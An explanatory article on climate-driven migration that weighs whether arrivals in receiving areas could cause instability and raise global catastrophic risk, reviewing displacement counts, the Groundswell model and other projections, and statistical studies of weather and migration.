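# Climate-driven migration, instability in receiving countries and global catastrophic risk

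## What is claimed, and the steps it depends on

Climate migration is the movement of people, forced or chosen, that a climate hazard such as drought, heat, flood or sea-level rise helps to cause. The term covers both a farmer who leaves for the city after several failed harvests and a family that flees a cyclone and goes home a week later. Most research concerns how many people will move and what happens to them. A smaller body of work, by security analysts and researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole, concerns the places where migrants arrive. These writers worry that large arrivals could bring riots, war or authoritarian government to those places, and that such disorder could make a global catastrophe more likely.

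The worry rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Climate hazards move large numbers of people who would otherwise have stayed.
2. Those people arrive in particular places, in numbers large enough to matter there.
3. Their arrival makes those places politically unstable.
4. That instability raises the probability of a global catastrophe.

Evidence for one of these does little for the next, so it helps to see what sort of evidence each could have.

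Researchers test the claim that hazards move people by comparing weather records with migration records, and they use models to project the relationship to 2050 or later. There are also direct counts of people who flee disasters. These counts are the firmest evidence, but they include people who would have fled storms and floods without climate change, as Philippine villagers fled typhoons long before anyone burned much coal.

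The claim about arrival matters a great deal because the effects of migration depend on where people settle. A million people may go almost unnoticed if they spread over the cities of a large country, but may outnumber the residents if they settle in one border district. Registration data show where displaced people live now. To project where people will move, researchers mostly rely on gravity models, in which movement between two places rises with their size and attractiveness and falls with distance.

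Whether arrivals destabilise a place is the most contested of the four questions. Researchers have compared violence in districts with many and few migrants, surveyed residents, and reconstructed particular crises. They have also looked for natural experiments, in which an accident of geography or policy sends migrants to some places and not others almost at random. This matters because migrants' destinations are not otherwise random. Whatever their real effect, arrivals will look harmless if migrants head for safe cities, and dangerous if migrants can get no further than just across the border from a war zone.

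A second difficulty is that "political instability" covers things as different as riots, armed conflict, the collapse of a government and the loss of democratic institutions. Evidence that arrivals shift votes towards an anti-immigration party does not show that they cause civil war. Arguing that migration could lead to global catastrophe probably requires showing that it causes the severe forms of instability, or explaining why a mild form in a powerful country would be enough.

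The last claim has the weakest support. Nobody has observed a modern global catastrophe, so researchers rely on a few historical cases in which refugee movements helped start wars between states, and on scenarios, war games and expert guesses.

Put together, the added danger is a sum over receiving areas, meaning the cities, provinces or countries where migrants arrive. For each one, multiply the extra probability of serious instability that the arrivals bring by the extra probability of global catastrophe that instability *there* would bring. Both are differences from what would have happened anyway, which is easy to forget when the receiving country was already fragile. And the two need not be large in the same places. Eastern Chad may be easy to destabilise, yet disorder there has few ways of harming the rest of the world. In France it is the other way round. The argument is strongest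 for places that score high on both counts, if there are any. (If there are none, climate change does not thereby become safe. Heat and crop failure can kill people who never move.)

### Refugees, displaced people and catastrophes

Displacement is narrower than migration. It means forced movement after a disaster or violence, often brief and over a short distance. A person who moves within their own country, by force or by choice, is an internal migrant. A refugee has crossed a border to escape persecution or war. The 1951 Refugee Convention requires a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as race, religion or political opinion. Climate hazards alone therefore do not normally make a person a refugee in law, although newspapers use the term "climate refugee". New Zealand rejected a claim for refugee status based on climate change from Ioane Teitiota of Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific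 state. The UN Human Rights Committee upheld that decision in a ruling published in 2020, but accepted that climate impacts could in principle become bad enough to bar a state from sending people back.

"Global catastrophic risk" broadly means the risk of harm on a world scale, but it has no single agreed definition. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022), a paper that urged more research on the worst outcomes of climate change, defines it as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. The paper uses "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10%, which other authors call a "global catastrophe". With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% loss would mean roughly 820 million deaths and a 25% loss roughly two billion. By comparison, the Second World War killed around 3% of humanity.

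So a civil war that migration helped to start, however terrible, falls far below either line. To reach them, the instability has to set off something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that governments are too weak to contain. Researchers call this kind of chain, in which one harm sets off others, a risk cascade.

An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, is worse still. If a quarter of the population died, about six billion people would remain, and they might well recover. Someone can consistently think that climate migration adds something to the risk of a 10% loss and almost nothing to the risk of extinction, so it helps to check which risk an author means. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the total risk by making other dangers worse.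 His main example is war between great powers. If instability in receiving countries affects the risk of extinction at all, it most plausibly does so in this indirect way.

### How many people move now

Two organisations keep the main global counts, and the numbers are easy to mix up.

The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC) counts forced movements inside countries. Its *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) gives 29.9 million movements after disasters in 2025. Weather caused 27.2 million of these, including 17.9 million from storms and just under 7.9 million from floods. Most of the non-weather movements followed earthquakes or tsunami alerts. The total was 35% lower than the 45.8 million in 2024. The lowest yearly total since 2016 was 17.5 million. The average was 23.3 million a year for 2016–2020 and 31.8 million for 2021–2025. Part of this apparent rise may come from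 changes in counting. Nigeria, for example, carried out its first nationwide assessment of disaster displacement in 2024 and no joint national assessment in 2025.

These are movements, and one person can account for several. More than a third of the 2025 total took place in the Philippines, where storms can drive the same households out repeatedly in a season. At least 2.4 million of the movements were evacuations ahead of a hazard, which IDMC considers a serious undercount. An evacuation is often a success, because people leave before the storm and survive it. At the end of 2025 about 13.6 million people were still living away from home because of a disaster, less than half the number of movements in the year. Conflict and violence caused 32.3 million movements during the year, but 68.6 million people were still displaced by them at the end of it. People mostly return fairly soon after fleeing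 weather, but often cannot if they fled war.

Drought accounts for only 529,000 of the movements, though it features prominently in accounts of climate and conflict. This figure probably greatly understates drought's influence, because people leave a failing farm gradually and for several reasons at once, and a count organised around sudden events will miss most of them. It will also miss nearly everyone who chose to move. No comparable global count of slow climate migration exists, which is one reason estimates of its future size differ so much.

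The other count, from the UN refugee agency UNHCR, covers people who have fled persecution, conflict and violence, but not those driven out by floods. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) puts the number of forcibly displaced people at 117.8 million at the end of 2025, or one in 70 people worldwide. That was 5.4 million fewer than a year earlier and the first fall in a decade.

The 117.8 million is a number of people at one moment and mostly concerns war, while the 29.9 million is a number of journeys in a year. The two figures therefore can't be meaningfully added, and neither is the number of climate migrants.

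### Where they arrive

Of the 117.8 million forcibly displaced people UNHCR counted, 58% had not left their own country. Among refugees and others in need of international protection, 65% were living in a country next to the one they had fled. Together these two groups come to about 92 million people, nearly four in five of the total, not counting any Palestine refugees or asylum-seekers who also live in neighbouring countries. Low- and middle-income countries hosted 68% of the refugees in UNHCR's care, including 1.9 million in Uganda and 1.5 million in Chad.

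As far as anyone can tell, people who flee disasters stay even closer to home, since most of them return. Long journeys cost money that poor households lack, and a drought usually leaves them with less. Relatives and people who speak the same language tend to be nearby. Borders are hard to cross without papers, and being displaced by a flood does not entitle anyone to a visa. Within a country, cities are the natural destination, and IDMC describes them as places of refuge for large numbers of displaced people seeking safety and work. The typical receiving area is therefore a city in the migrant's own country or a district across the nearest border, in a region that is itself poor.

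Displaced people often move to a region with the same weather. On 6 November 2026, UNHCR published a report on the hazards they face. Nearly 90 million displaced people, about three in four, live in countries with high to severe exposure to dangers such as drought, floods and extreme heat, according to Global Issues' *‘No Escape’ for refugees on the frontlines of the climate crisis* (2026), a reposted UN News story. Those countries include Afghanistan and Bangladesh, according to The Straits Times' *90 million displaced people at risk from climate threats* (2026).

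The figure of 90 million counts people by where they live, whatever made them flee, so it is not a count of climate migrants. It also covers whole countries, including their safer parts. Monira Bahraldin, a refugee in UNHCR's report, left El Fasher in Sudan in June 2023 because of the war. She now lives in a settlement in eastern Chad, where she sometimes goes a week without finding safe water and the nearby seasonal riverbeds are drying up. The climate hazard there strains the receiving area and may force refugees to move again, along with their hosts. This complicates the four-step argument, because if a place like this becomes unstable, it will be hard to tell the effect of the arrivals from the effect of the drought.

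Receiving countries can also push people back across the border, in which case any resulting instability appears in the country of origin. Iran and Pakistan had taken in Afghans for more than four decades before tightening their policies, and UNHCR reports that about 2.9 million Afghans returned in 2025, most with little or no choice.

### Why wealthy countries still matter

Even if most people stay in poor regions, wealthy countries remain relevant to the argument, partly because their share of refugees is substantial. High-income countries hosted 29% of refugees at the end of 2025, and Germany, with 2.7 million, hosted the second-largest number in the world after Colombia.

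Political reaction does not seem to be proportional to the number of migrants, either. In January 2025 a US executive order suspended the entry of most refugees through the country's resettlement programme. Worldwide arrivals through resettlement and sponsorship then fell from 188,800 in 2024 to 81,800 in 2025, by UNHCR's figures. Even the 2024 total was only about half of one per cent of the world's refugees. A government that stops so small an inflow is responding to something other than a strain on housing or schools. The argument depends only on whether the prospect of migration can change politics in a powerful state, not on migrants arriving in vast numbers.

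This matters for global risk because wealthy states have influence far beyond their borders. They pay for most humanitarian aid and climate finance, and only about 10% of climate finance goes to fragile and conflict-affected countries even now. Several wealthy states also have nuclear weapons. If their governments turned inward or lost their democratic institutions, the effects would spread through alliances, arms control and the handling of pandemics, in a way that the effects of a government falling in a small, poor country would not.

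Still, a receiving area can be a poor city in a nuclear-armed state. In 2025, Pakistan recorded three million disaster displacements and India 672,000, and each has nuclear weapons aimed at the other. China, also nuclear-armed, recorded 3.5 million. The most worrying version of the argument may involve South Asia and not Europe or North America.

### Climate change as a "threat multiplier"

Few of the writers who take this chain seriously think that migration alone would bring disaster. They usually call climate change a "threat multiplier", a phrase coined by Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official. She ran the board of eleven retired admirals and generals that produced *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, published in 2007 by the CNA Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy. The board was thinking mainly of volatile countries in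 Africa, Asia and the Middle East whose governments already struggled to provide food and water. It named migration as one way trouble there could spread, and expected pressure on Europe and the United States to admit more people. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, took up the idea in a 2009 report to the General Assembly, and the Pentagon adopted it in a 2014 defence review.

Calling climate change a threat multiplier means claiming that it makes other dangers more likely or worse without being the main cause of any. People who use the phrase have in mind places like South Sudan in 2025. The country recorded 864,000 movements from conflict, its highest figure since civil war broke out there, and another 489,000 from disasters. IDMC attributes the worsening disputes over land to the spread of weapons, splintering armed groups, a disrupted economy and a faltering peace agreement. It adds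 that more than 256,000 people who had fled from abroad, mainly from Sudan, increased the pressure. Seasonal floods are not blamed for the war, but they overlapped with the fighting and affected the same people.

Someone can call climate change a "threat multiplier" without believing that it starts wars by itself, or that migration is the route by which it does harm. The phrase also doesn't specify the size of the effect, since 1.02 and ten are both multipliers. Taken literally, it implies that a threat close to zero stays close to zero, so the effect should be concentrated in places that are already in trouble, though people who use the phrase do not always draw that conclusion. This fits South Sudan, but it makes it harder to argue from the same premise for instability in rich, settled democracies.

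Some scholars object to the framing. Betsy Hartmann, who has written on population and security policy, argued in a 2010 article that talk of climate refugees and climate conflict revives old, poorly supported stories about poor people degrading their land and then fighting over it. She also argued that such talk invites a military response to development problems. If she is right, warnings that climate migration will cause hostility in receiving countries could add to that hostility.

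The idea that climate hazards multiply threats can be made testable. It predicts that a drought, or an influx of people fleeing one, should raise violence more in places with a recent history of conflict or ethnic exclusion than in places without. In a statistical analysis, this would appear as an interaction between the drought or influx and that history. Without such a test, the idea is nearly impossible to refute, because a drought followed by war fits it, and a drought followed by peace can be explained by saying there was no threat to multiply.

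## Models that project how many people will move

Norman Myers, a British environmentalist, made the best-known forecast of climate migration, 200 million people, in the 1990s, before the models that now give similar totals. He estimated that at least 25 million people had already lost a secure livelihood to drought, soil erosion and similar causes by 1995. He thought that number could double by 2010, and that global warming might eventually affect as many as 200 million.

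Myers reached the larger figure mostly by counting people on threatened coasts. He put them at 162 million by mid-century, including 73 million in China and 26 million in Bangladesh, and added 50 million people at risk from drought. He assumed that everyone at risk would leave, rather than build sea walls, change crops or move a few kilometres inland. He also did not subtract the people who would have left anyway, although Chinese villagers were then moving to cities in enormous numbers to find work. Myers conceded that the estimate had needed "heroic extrapolations".

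In 2005 the United Nations University repeated the forecast for 2010, giving it as 50 million environmental refugees, and the UN Environment Programme published an online map of where they would come from. In 2011 a journalist compared the map with recent censuses and found that the population had grown in several of the marked places, including the Seychelles and the Solomon Islands. The agency then took the map down. According to *Climate change and human mobility* (2023), a paper from the UN's migration agency, IOM, several widely circulated predictions from those years either failed to come true or drew criticism as alarmist and lacking in rigour.

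It is hard to say exactly how wrong Myers's forecast was, because he meant people who could not go home, and nobody was counting them. IDMC counted about 42 million displacements by disasters in 2010, which is close to the forecast if it is read loosely to cover all such displacements.

The UK government's Foresight programme, which commissions long-range scientific reviews, made a more basic objection in *Migration and Global Environmental Change* (2011). The report argued that a total of climate migrants was the wrong thing to estimate, because people move for economic, social, political, demographic and environmental reasons, and the environment mostly works through the others, above all through income. If a farmer leaves after three bad harvests, with a debt to pay and a cousin in the city, any rule that assigns his move to one cause is arbitrary. A total also hides people who may be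 in more danger than most migrants. Some move towards hazards, and the report projected that 114 to 192 million more people would live on urban floodplains in Africa and Asia in 2060 than in 2000. Others, whom the report called "trapped populations", are too poor to leave at all.

Modellers can avoid the problem of the farmer because they don't need to decide why any one person moved. They only need to estimate how many more people would move in a warming world than in an otherwise identical world without warming. Most of the serious models are designed to do this.

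### How the Groundswell model works

The most quoted of these models is the World Bank's Groundswell. Its first report, in 2018, covered three regions. *Groundswell Part 2* (Clement, Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) added three more and projected up to 216 million internal climate migrants by 2050 across 106 countries.

The model divides each country into squares about 14 kilometres across and distributes the country's future population among them decade by decade, once with climate impacts and once without. The researchers infer migration from the differences between the two distributions, without simulating anyone's decision to leave.

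A gravity equation does the spreading. Each square *i* gets a score, *v*, which the researchers call its population potential:

$$v_i = A_i \, l_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} P_j^{\alpha} \, e^{-\beta d_{ij}}$$

*P* is the number of people in each square *j*, and *d* is the distance between that square and the one being scored. The exponential term shrinks with distance at a rate set by *β*, while *α* sets how strongly large populations attract people. A square scores well if many people live in or near it. Population stands in for jobs, wages and schools because most of the world lacks consistent data on them. The term *l* is a mask that falls to zero where people cannot settle, such as on steep or protected land. *A* adjusts for local conditions. Values above 1 make a square more attractive than its population alone would make it, and values below 1 make it less attractive.

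The model takes each country's total population growth from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a standard set of scenarios for how populations and economies may develop. It distributes each decade's urban and rural growth separately, in proportion to the scores. It then recalculates the scores from the new populations and repeats the process to 2050.

Climate change affects the model's projections through *l* and *A*. Rising seas change the mask, which closes low-lying land to new settlement. The researchers assumed that sea-level rise and storm surge would together reach one metre if emissions are low and two metres if they are high. Most of that must be surge, since climate scientists expect the sea level to rise by only about 20 centimetres by 2050. The model therefore treats land that a storm might occasionally flood much like land that is permanently under water.

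Water and crops act through *A*, and the result depends most on how the researchers estimated this effect. They first fitted *α* and *β* to the population changes of 1990–2000 and 2000–2010, leaving climate out. The fitted model got every square somewhat wrong, so they calculated the value of *A* that would have made each square's prediction exactly right. They then used a regression to estimate how these values of *A* varied with water supplies and crop yields, measured as deviations from their 1970–2010 average. They treated this relationship as the climate effect and applied it to the water supplies and harvests projected for later decades.

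This is a clever use of poor data, but the climate coefficient can include the effect of a war, a new road or a lost farm subsidy that happened to coincide with a dry decade. Few countries had good enough censuses to estimate coefficients, so the model applies Morocco's to all of North Africa, the Kyrgyz Republic's to all of Central Asia, and the Democratic Republic of Congo's to the rest of Central Africa.

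### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, a delta has 4 million people, a city has 8 million, and a town halfway between them has 2 million. Here *α* is 1, and attraction halves over the distance from one place to the next, so it falls to a quarter between the delta and the city. With no climate impacts, the delta's score is its own 4, plus half of the town's 2, plus a quarter of the city's 8, which makes 7. The town scores 8 and the city 10.

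Suppose the country will gain 5 million people this decade. In a second run, declining water supplies and harvests cut the delta's *A* to 0.5, and nothing else changes.

| | Delta | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start (millions) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Score without climate impacts | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Growth without climate impacts (millions) | 1.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Score with climate impacts | 3.5 | 8 | 10 |
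| Growth with climate impacts (millions) | 0.81 | 1.86 | 2.33 |
| Difference (millions) | −0.59 | +0.26 | +0.33 |

The model's estimate would be 590,000 climate migrants, the sum of the positive differences, even though the delta's population has grown from 4 million to 4.81 million. The researchers assume that birth and death rates are the same in both runs, so they count the missing growth as people who left or never came.

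Only relative damage affects the model's results, so if drought halved *A* in all three places, each would keep its share of the growth and the model would count no climate migrants. Because the 5 million is fixed in advance, climate change also cannot push anyone out of the country in the model.

### What Groundswell projects

Clement and colleagues ran three scenarios. The pessimistic one combines high emissions with unequal development. The "more inclusive development" scenario also has high emissions, but less inequality and slower population growth in poor countries. The "more climate-friendly" scenario has much lower emissions but unequal development. They ran each scenario four times, using two climate models and two sets of water and crop simulations. The table gives the average number of internal climate migrants by 2050, in millions, with the range in brackets.

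| Region | Pessimistic | More inclusive development | More climate-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 71.1 (56.5–85.7) | 53.4 (42.1–64.8) | 28.3 (17.4–39.3) |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 36.2 (24.1–48.4) | 27.3 (18.1–36.5) | 20.2 (8.5–31.8) |
| South Asia | 35.7 (30.9–40.5) | 21.1 (18.1–24.1) | 16.9 (11.4–22.4) |
| North Africa | 13.0 (6.6–19.3) | 9.9 (5.8–13.9) | 4.5 (2.9–6.1) |
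| Latin America | 10.7 (4.3–17.1) | 10.6 (4.9–16.2) | 5.8 (2.2–9.4) |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 3.7 (2.2–5.1) | 3.0 (1.9–4.1) | 2.7 (1.8–3.6) |
| Total | 170.3 (124.6–216.1) | 125.2 (90.9–159.7) | 78.4 (44.2–112.6) |

The headline range therefore runs from 44 million to 216 million people. *New Climate Migration Modelling Puts a Human Face on Climate Impacts*, a summary by Alex de Sherbinin, one of the project's lead authors, starts the range at 48 million, as do some other accounts, but the World Bank's own table gives 44.2 million. Both ends are extreme even among the model's own results. The upper figure is the sum of the six regional maximums, so it would be reached only if every region hit the top of its range at once. The pessimistic average is 170 million, which is 2.3% of the population of the regions covered and a little over four million people a year over the four decades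 from 2010.

North Africa has the largest projected share of its population becoming climate migrants, about 6% on average in the pessimistic scenario, because water is already scarce there and many people live in the Nile Delta. Bangladesh alone accounts for 13.3 million projected climate migrants, more than a third of South Asia's total.

For instability, the destinations matter more than the totals. The model's "hotspots", the places it projects will gain people, include Cairo, Algiers, Tunis, Tripoli and the corridor from Casablanca to Rabat. They also include the Ferghana Valley, which Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan share and where nearly a quarter of Central Asia's people live. Fighting there between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks killed hundreds of people in 2010. But the threshold for a hotspot is low, and a grid square in Central Asia can qualify by gaining little more than one extra person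 per square kilometre by 2050.

### What the count leaves out

Groundswell counts only lasting moves of at least about 14 kilometres within a country. It leaves out seasonal moves for work, people who flee a storm and come back, and most effects of sudden disasters, unless the disasters recur for years. This means its figures barely overlap with the tens of millions of disaster displacements that IDMC records each year, so it makes no sense to add them or check one against the other.

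The model also omits conflict and most rich countries. The researchers excluded Syria, Iraq, Lebanon and their neighbours because war and refugee flows had made the starting populations too uncertain. They left out the small island states because the water and crop data come in squares 55 kilometres wide, which is too coarse for them. The model therefore doesn't cover Syria or the sinking Pacific islands, two of the places that feature most in public debate about climate migration.

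Clement and colleagues consider their totals conservative for these reasons. That is fair, but other omissions could make the totals too high. The model does not account for new irrigation, crops or sea defences that could let people stay. It also has no budget constraint, so a household with no money moves as readily as any other.

The team tested the model by hiding half the squares in Mexico and Ethiopia, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting how many people the hidden squares would hold in 2010. Adding climate data lowered the average error from 12.8% to 11.3% in Mexico and from 17.3% to 15.4% in Ethiopia, so water and harvests help a little in predicting where people live. But the test only filled gaps in a map for a decade partly covered by the data used to fit the model, so it did not show that the model could have predicted the next decade.

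### A similar model of Africa

In 2023 the Africa Climate Mobility Initiative, a partnership of the African Union, the World Bank and UN agencies, published projections in *African Shifts*. Several Groundswell researchers worked on it and reused Groundswell's approach, adding river floods and ecosystem changes to the water, crop and sea-level inputs. According to NASA, which hosts the data, the model runs in five-year steps from 2020 to 2050 and combines two development pathways with three emissions pathways.

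Two of its researchers, Simpson and Rosengaertner (2023), report in *Migration could help people adapt to the impacts of climate change* that up to 113 million people in Africa, or 5% of the population, could move within their own countries by 2050. This is close to Groundswell's maximums for Sub-Saharan and North Africa, which add up to 105 million.

The local results are less reliable. Groundswell projects that climate impacts will cause people to leave Alexandria, on the Egyptian coast. *African Shifts* projects that climate impacts will move people into Alexandria and out of Lagos, another growing coastal city. These closely related models, built by overlapping teams, disagree about whether a city of several million will gain or lose people, so neither is much use for predicting that city's politics in 2050.

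The African researchers also used a separate statistical model to project movement across borders, which Groundswell could not do. Simpson and Rosengaertner put climate-driven movement between African countries at 1.2 million people by 2050, about a tenth of all cross-border migration on the continent. Past data lowered this estimate because better harvests at home had gone with more emigration. The projection for internal movement is about a hundred times larger, but it comes from a different kind of model, so the ratio between the two is not reliable.

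### Comparing the models with each other and with the past

*The magnitude of climate change-induced migration* (Schewe and Beyer, May 2025) identifies seven models that project climate migration for a continent or the world. It compares their results for Africa, because that allowed the most comparisons. Jacob Schewe had worked on both Groundswell and *African Shifts*, so he was partly reviewing his own work. The figures below are millions of additional moves because of climate change by about 2050, with medium-high or high emissions.

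| Type of model | Out of or between African countries | Within African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of heat on national income only | 0.02 to 0.4 | – |
| Cross-border gravity model from *African Shifts*, scaled up to include other continents | 0.2 to 1.9 | – |
| Model of the world economy, with wages and costs of moving | 3 to 9 | −7 to +2 |
| Simulated individuals responding to drought (end of century, largest flows only) | more than 5 | more than 4 |
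| Regression on temperature and rainfall, worldwide | 15 to 30 | – |
| Regression on temperature and rainfall, Sub-Saharan Africa, from 2012 | 30 to 280 | – |
| Groundswell and *African Shifts* population model | – | 50 to 110 |

Projections of cross-border migration differ by a factor of about a hundred, even after excluding the highest and lowest. Some models project that climate change will increase movement within countries, and others project that it will not. Schewe and Beyer note that these projections diverge more than the early predictions did, despite using better methods.

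Projections vary partly because some models include only the effect of heat on national income, and these project less migration than models that also include floods and storms. But the models differ in so many ways that Schewe and Beyer could not trace the variation to particular modelling choices.

A model that reproduced past migration trends would deserve more trust, but only two of the seven had been compared with those trends, and neither matched them.

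A migration model can fit past data well but be poor at projecting change. Many people move from Mexico to the United States in every decade, and very few move from Mexico to Mongolia. A gravity model that captures such differences will explain most of the variation between pairs of countries. It may still fail to explain why Mexican migration to the United States rose in the 1990s and then fell, which is the kind of change a projection is meant to predict. Schewe and Beyer point out that this problem affects migration research in general, not only research on climate.

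Three of the seven models are regressions that estimate how past changes in weather affected migration, then apply that relationship to a hotter future. This approach assumes that a drought will have the same effect on migration even as other conditions change. In standard scenarios, the world economy grows three- to eightfold by 2100, and a family with five times the income will probably respond differently to a bad harvest.

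The models disagree even about the past effect of climate change. One implies that warming since pre-industrial times prevented between 20,000 and 40,000 moves out of African countries from 1990 to 2020. In another, changes in the weather between 1960 and 2000 led to five million additional moves abroad and 170 million from the countryside to cities. The two estimates cannot both be complete, though the first covers only the effect of heat on incomes.

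### People exposed and people who move

The largest numbers in public debate, those in the billions, are counts of people who will live in places with a dangerous or unfamiliar climate, not outputs of migration models.

The most influential projections come from research on the "human climate niche". Chi Xu and colleagues' *Future of the human climate niche* (2020) found that over the past 6,000 years people have been concentrated in a narrow band of temperatures, most densely where the yearly average is around 13°C. It projected how warming would shift this band and estimated that one to three billion people could be left outside it by 2070, depending on emissions and population growth. With high emissions, a third of humanity would live in places with an average temperature above 29°C, which today is found almost only in the Sahara.

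Timothy Lenton and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (2023) that current policies would lead to about 2.7°C of warming and leave about a third of people outside the human climate niche by the end of the century. They also found that more than 600 million people are already outside it.

That last figure shows why exposure is a poor guide to migration. The 600 million people it counts live there now. Many have air conditioning, irrigation or relatives they will not leave, and many cannot afford to move. Both teams calculated how many people would be exposed if nobody moved, so their counts may be good measures of suffering but cannot be forecasts of movement.

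Counts of people at risk are often mistaken for forecasts of how many will move. In 2020 the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank based in Sydney, added up the populations of 31 countries that faced severe ecological threats and had little capacity to cope. The total was 1.2 billion, and newspapers reported it as the number of people climate change could displace by 2050. This repeats Myers's method, but counts the populations of whole countries instead of coasts.

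### Models in which warming keeps people at home

In the poorest countries, emigration tends to rise with income because more families can afford the journey. It falls only once a country is prosperous enough that people prefer to stay. A drought in a very poor country can therefore reduce emigration, while the same loss of income in a middle-income country increases it.

*Climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility* (Hélène Benveniste, Michael Oppenheimer and Marc Fleurbaey, 2022) links a standard model of the economic damage from climate change to a global model of migration between regions, and tracks people at different income levels within each region. With medium emissions and development, it projects that climate change will reduce emigration among the poorest by more than 10% in 2100, compared with a world without climate change. In harsher scenarios with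 catastrophic damage, the reduction is as high as 35%.

*Livelihood, education goals affect migration under climate change* (Stefanacci, 2026) describes a detailed model of Senegal that simulates individual people, developed by a team led from Penn State University. When the team gave these simulated people aspirations, such as paying for an education now to earn more later, where they migrated changed considerably. Income losses from floods and droughts could also limit the options of the most vulnerable.

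*The geography of climate migration* (2021), by the economists Michał Burzyński, Frédéric Docquier and Hendrik Scheewel, models working-age people who choose where to live by weighing wages against the cost of moving, including the cost of getting past border controls. Warming lowers productivity in hot places, and the sea floods some land. In moderate climate scenarios, 70 to 108 million workers move over the century, mostly within their own countries. Those who reach rich countries tend to be better educated. They raise the number of foreigners in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, by only 6–9%, or roughly ten million people at today's numbers. A later model, in *Climate Change, Inequality, and Human Migration* (2022) by Burzyński and other colleagues, projects that a median of 62 million working-age people will relocate because of climate change over the century. It is the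 world-economy model in Schewe and Beyer's comparison, where more Africans cross borders by 2050 and possibly fewer move internally, so Africa may be an exception to the mostly domestic pattern.

If these models are right, wealthy countries face a modest extra inflow of relatively skilled people. The heaviest losses fall on people who are trapped where they live, and an argument based on instability in receiving areas leaves those losses out. Trapped people may also riot or starve, but climate change would then be doing the damage without migration.

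### Which numbers can carry weight

*Bridging the Gap Between Climate Mobility Modeling and Policy Action* (Ober, Goh et al., 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign policy think tank, is the most recent survey of the field. It examines 37 models, almost all of which run to 2050 or later. Seventeen consider only internal migration, eleven cover only Bangladesh or the United States, and about a quarter treat sea-level rise as the main or only hazard. Migration records are patchy or absent in the places most vulnerable to climate change, so the models have the least data where they would be most useful. The team also consulted 19 officials, donors, planners and activists. They were most familiar with projections from the World Bank, the news organisation ProPublica and First Street, a company that models climate risk to property, and were least likely to have come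 across the academic models.

A margin of error cannot express this uncertainty. Decision theorists call uncertainty deep when experts cannot agree on the right model or on how probable the outcomes are. The middle value of the seven African projections would be meaningless because they are not measurements of the same thing. The geographer Robert McLeman argues in *Thresholds in climate migration* (2018) that households first adapt where they are, and that people start to leave in large numbers only when that stops working, sometimes quite suddenly. Data from a mild climate contain few such departures, so the true figure could be well above the projections as well as below them.

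Researchers at DCID, Duke University's centre for international development, concluded that forecasting models cannot yet provide reliable numbers and are best used to explore possible futures. De Sherbinin also acknowledges that Groundswell's numbers and locations are "almost certain to be different" from what happens by 2050.

Groundswell's comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than its totals. If the team overestimated how strongly people respond to water and harvests, every scenario's total is too high, but much of the error cancels out when one total is divided by another. The average projection of internal climate migration is 54% lower with low emissions and 26% lower with more inclusive development. The World Bank's foreword cites a reduction of up to 80%, but that compares the bottom of one range with the top of another.

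"Tens of millions of additional internal migrants in poor countries by 2050" is a reasonable working assumption, though it rests mainly on one family of models, and the 2022 model by Burzyński and colleagues contradicts it for Africa. The claim that climate change will send hundreds of millions of people across borders by then has less support and rests mainly on the two regressions on temperature and rainfall. The 2012 regression reaches such numbers for Sub-Saharan Africa at the upper end of its range, and Schewe and Beyer report that the other gives 100 to 200 million additional moves worldwide, not counting those out of rich countries. Most cross-border projections for Africa are below ten million. Cross-border movement is also hard to predict over much shorter periods. In early 2026 UNHCR described a machine-learning model, built on its own registrations of refugees and asylum-seekers,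 to anticipate displacement from slow climate change in East, Central and West Africa, but UNHCR still regards the link between climate change and displacement as very hard to establish.

The most important figure for the argument about instability is how many people will arrive in a particular city or border district, and how fast. The models predict this least well, as Alexandria shows. Past large arrivals are better evidence of what such arrivals do to a place than the models are.

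## Statistical studies of weather and past migration

Projecting climate migration requires knowing how people have responded to weather so far. The effect of weather is hard to isolate because dry countries differ from wet ones in many other ways. Niger is dry and poor, and people would leave it for richer places even if the rains never failed. Most researchers therefore compare each place with itself over time, for example by testing whether more people left Niger after years of poor rain than after years of good rain.

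The usual tool is a regression of this form:

$$M_{it} = \beta W_{it} + \mu_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*M* is migration out of place *i* in year *t*, and *W* is the weather there that year. The term *μ* captures everything about a place that stays the same, such as its distance from Europe. The term *λ* captures whatever affects all places in one year, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. The coefficient *β* is the effect of weather that is unusual for that place. Whether the rains fail in 2011 or 2012 is mostly chance, so researchers treat the timing of droughts as almost random.

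*β* measures the response to a temporary weather shock, but climate change is a lasting shift. A family that loses one harvest can sell livestock, borrow from relatives and wait. If eight harvests in ten fail, it runs out of livestock to sell, so the response to a single bad year may understate the effect of decades of warming. It can also overstate the effect, because farmers who expect the heat to last may plant sorghum or dig wells, which few would do for one hot summer. Some people who leave after a drought had also planned to go the following year anyway, so they appear as extra migrants in yearly data but not in data by decade.

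### Pooling thirty studies

*A Meta-Analysis of Country-Level Studies on Environmental Change and Migration* (Hoffmann, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) combined 1,803 estimates from 30 papers, nearly all using some version of this design. To make the estimates comparable, it expressed each one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity usually varies. On average, a change of one standard deviation in the weather or in exposure to disasters raised migration by 0.021 standard deviations.

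The estimated effect of hot weather on migration is small. If yearly emigration rates in a group of countries have a standard deviation of two people per thousand, an unusually hot year would add about 42 emigrants per million residents. Of the 30 papers, 27 concluded that the environment matters for migration, but only 23% of the individual estimates were positive and statistically significant. Another 5.5% were significantly negative, meaning that bad weather reduced migration, and the rest were not statistically significant.

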